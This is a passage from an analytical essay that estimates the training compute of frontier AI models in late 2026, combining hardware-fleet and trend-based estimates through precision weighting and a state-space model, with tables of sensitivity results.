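Uncertainty about the share of the fleet accounts for 1.21 of the total variance of 1.51, or 80 per cent. Run length accounts for 11 per cent, and chip count and utilisation for about 5 per cent each. If Epoch AI could count every chip exactly, the interval would narrow only from a factor of 7.5 either way to a factor of 7.2. If developers disclosed enough to cut the error in the share from a factor of 3 to 1.5, the interval would narrow to a factor of about 3.1 either way.

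The errors in the share of chips used and the length of the training run may be correlated. A developer with a fixed budget might train on a smaller share of its chips for longer. A correlation of −0.5 would narrow the interval to a factor of 5.5 in either direction. But a developer that prioritizes one model might give it both more chips and more time, and a correlation of +0.5 would widen the interval to a factor of 10. Either correlation would change the interval far more than knowing the exact number of chips would.

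### Outside guesses for the newest models

In a comment under backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a hypothetical figure for pretraining Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is the same model trained for longer. If reinforcement learning and the extra pretraining together took as much compute as the original pretraining, the total training compute for Fable 5.2 would be 6 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly above the estimate for Grok 4.

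According to Stewart, Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's capability index in November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. It isn't necessarily the largest model, because better training methods can also raise a model's score. Nesov thinks methods that became available in 2026 improve a model about as much as tripling its compute. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP.

The hardware formula gives a range of about 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. This range corresponds to training on 3 to 30 per cent of OpenAI's assumed fleet for 120 days, with each 1 per cent adding about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If Google trained Gemini 4 at about the same time, each 1 per cent of DeepMind's assumed fleet would add about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the same range of shares would give 2.7 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP.

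The parameter counts reported for the newest Grok models are of limited help in estimating training compute. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that Grok V9-Medium finished training by early June with 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the production model at the time. Nesov's guesses for Claude assume that one parameter in eight is active and that training uses 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter. With those ratios, V9-Medium's pretraining would have taken only 1.3 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, far less than Grok 4.

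Grok 5 is much larger, but SpaceXAI had not released it by early December. Elon Musk said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion, but he did not say which would become Grok 5. The same ratios give 2 to 4 × 10^26 FLOP for the 6-trillion-parameter model and 6 to 11 × 10^26 FLOP for the 10-trillion-parameter model.

A check against Grok 4 suggests that these figures are too low. Grok 4's base model has about 3 trillion parameters, since 凤凰网 reports that 6 trillion is double its size. Nesov's ratios would then give Grok 4 at most 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Epoch's estimate. If the ratios stay the same, training compute grows with the square of model size, so scaling up from Epoch's estimate instead gives 2 × 10^27 FLOP for the 6-trillion model and 5.6 × 10^27 for the 10-trillion one. Training the larger model would then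 take all of Colossus 2 more than five months, which is hard to believe while the site trains several models and rents out chips.

| Model | Status in early December 2026 | Training compute, FLOP | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Released | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Claude Fable 5 | Released | 3 × 10^26, pretraining only | Nesov's hypothetical figure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released | 3 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 | 3 to 30 per cent of OpenAI's fleet |
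| Gemini 4 | Released | 2.7 × 10^26 to 2.7 × 10^27 | 3 to 30 per cent of DeepMind's fleet |
| Grok 5, if 6 trillion parameters | Unreleased | 2 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 | Parameter count, two methods |
| Grok 5, if 10 trillion parameters | Unreleased | 6 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^27 | Parameter count, two methods |
| Anthropic's next large model | Pretraining postponed to January 2027 | 1.5 × 10^27, pretraining only | Nesov's guess |

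Counting unreleased models would raise the hardware estimate moderately, from 1.1 × 10^27 to about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for a run that ended in early December, with the other inputs unchanged. The midpoint of that run was in early October, when a fleet growing fourfold a year was about 1.4 times as large as on 1 July.

### Weighting two estimates by precision

An analyst can combine two independent estimates by giving more weight to the one with the smaller error. If m₁ and m₂ are their logarithms and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, the combined value is

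m = (m₁/σ₁² + m₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and its variance is 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 is a good test case because Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The estimate from electrical power was 384,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 276,000 to 485,000. The estimate from spending was 506,000, with an interval of 297,000 to 773,000. A weighted average, in which the more precise power estimate gets 74 per cent of the weight, is 412,000, with an interval of 323,000 to 526,000. Epoch AI used the power estimate alone because OpenAI had disclosed its power directly, while the spending model needs assumptions to infer the size of the year-end fleet from a year's spending.

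Frontier compute can also be estimated by extrapolating from Grok 4, which used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 2.5 to 5 times a year over 17 months gives 1.8 to 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP, with a geometric midpoint of 3.0 × 10^27. The Grok 4 figure is uncertain by a factor of about 3, and uncertainty in the growth rate contributes a factor of 1.6, for a combined uncertainty of a factor of 3.5.

That error is close to the hardware estimate's factor of 3.4, so the two estimates get nearly equal weight. Together they give 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. If their errors were independent, the combined estimate would have a standard deviation of a factor of 2.4 and a 90 per cent interval from 4 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP.

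### A state-space model

Weighting two numbers once is enough for a single date. To keep an estimate up to date as records arrive, an analyst can use a state-space model, which treats the true series as hidden and links each kind of record to it. Let x_t be the logarithm of frontier compute in month t and g_t its monthly growth:

x_t = x_(t−1) + g_(t−1) + noise

g_t = g_(t−1) + noise

A disclosed or estimated compute figure measures x_t directly, with some error. Hardware measures k_t, the logarithm of the compute that the largest fleet could perform in a standard run:

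k_t = x_t − b + error

Here b is the logarithm of the share of the fleet that works on the run. Each month the model predicts x_t from the previous month, then corrects the prediction with any new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P / (P + R)

The trend is the prediction, with variance P, and the hardware estimate is the measurement, with variance R. In base-10 logarithms, P is 0.30 and R is 0.28, so K, the weight given to the measurement, is about 0.51. The combined estimate is therefore about halfway between the trend's 27.48 and the hardware estimate's 27.04, at 27.26, or 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP, as before.

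A state-space model can use information that arrives late. If xAI published Grok 4's true total tomorrow, the analyst would enter it at July 2025 and rerun the model, which would correct the estimate for every later month. A compute figure for a developer whose fleet is known would also improve the estimate of b. However, these equations allow the frontier to fall, which is impossible. A more careful version would allow only zero or upward steps, and the analyst would have to fit it by simulation.

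### Shared mistakes and disagreement

The combined interval is too narrow if both estimates depend on the same assumptions. For example, if Epoch's figure for Grok 4 relies on the same utilisation and run length as the hardware estimate, an error in either value could push both estimates in the same direction.

If two estimates have the same standard deviation σ and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance when the errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it when ρ = 1.

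| Correlation between the errors | Standard deviation | 90 per cent interval, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 4.2 times |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 times |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 6.9 times |

A correlation of 0.5 seems a fair guess, since the two estimates share some assumptions but start from different records. It gives a median of 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP and an interval of 3 × 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. A run at the top of that range would take almost the whole fleet, which the calculation doesn't take into account. Cutting off everything above the realistic ceiling of 5.4 × 10^27 lowers the median to about 1.5 × 10^27 and the upper end of the interval to about 4.6 × 10^27. The lower end stays near 3 × 10^26, but frontier compute could be that low only if Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is too high.

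Another weakness of precision weighting is that its variance formula uses only the two stated errors, so the combined estimate has the same uncertainty however far apart the two estimates are. Suppose the trend had given 10^28 FLOP and the hardware 10^26, with the same errors as before. The formula would put the answer near 10^27, with a standard deviation of 2.4, even though such a large gap suggests that at least one method is badly wrong.

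An analyst can allow for this by adding an extra variance τ² to both estimates, just large enough to make the gap between them unsurprising:

(m₁ − m₂)² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2τ²

In the example, this raises the standard deviation of the combined value from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 10. The actual estimates, 1.1 and 3.0 × 10^27, differ by only 0.6 of the expected standard deviation, so τ² is zero. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because almost any two reasonable estimates would agree with errors this large.

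### What more data would not settle

More data can reduce some of this uncertainty but not all of it. Suppose developers disclosed the fleet share for several large runs, and the shares varied by a factor of 3. With four disclosures, an analyst would know the typical share among those developers to within a factor of 1.7, and with 16 to within a factor of 1.3. This is ordinary noise, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. (The share for any single undisclosed run would still vary by a factor of 3.)

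Collecting more cases doesn't correct the bias from selective disclosure. If silent developers use three times the share that disclosing developers use, the estimate for them will be too low by a factor of three, whether the analyst has four cases or 400. The state-space model doesn't correct this bias either, because adding the same amount to x_t and b leaves k_t unchanged. Without compute figures, hardware records therefore can't distinguish a developer with small runs from one with large runs. They could show how fast the frontier was growing if b stayed constant, but that is also an assumption.

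Describing the share only with a bell curve would therefore be misleading. If an analyst assumes only that the share lies between 2 and 40 per cent, the hardware estimate ranges from 2 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP, even with every other input known exactly. No value in that range is more likely than another unless the analyst has a reason to prefer some shares to others. The central estimate here relies on the newest closed models resembling the few runs whose share is known or estimated.

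### How the answer moves

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the ceiling. The joint estimate gives the trend and the hardware equal weight.

| Assumption | Hardware estimate, FLOP | Joint estimate, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Central values | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 3 per cent of the fleet on the run | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 30 per cent of the fleet on the run | 3.3 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
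| Run lasts 7.5 months | 1.7 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit training, 1.5 times as fast | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| Fivefold yearly growth since Grok 4 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^27 |
| No growth since Grok 4 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^26 |

Nearly doubling the length of the run raises the hardware estimate by only about half, because a longer run with the same end date has an earlier midpoint, when the fleet was smaller. The 8-bit case may be more accurate than the central one, since Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use that format. However, Nesov's revised guess for Claude assumes 16-bit.

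Varying the assumed share of the fleet changes the hardware estimate by a factor of ten and the joint estimate by a factor of three. The joint estimate changes less only because it also relies on the trend, which assumes that the largest runs kept growing after July 2025. If every leading developer followed the practice Anthropic described for most of its 2026 models and used under 3 per cent of its chips, no run from mid-2026 would have reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 could then still be the largest released model, 17 months after its launch.
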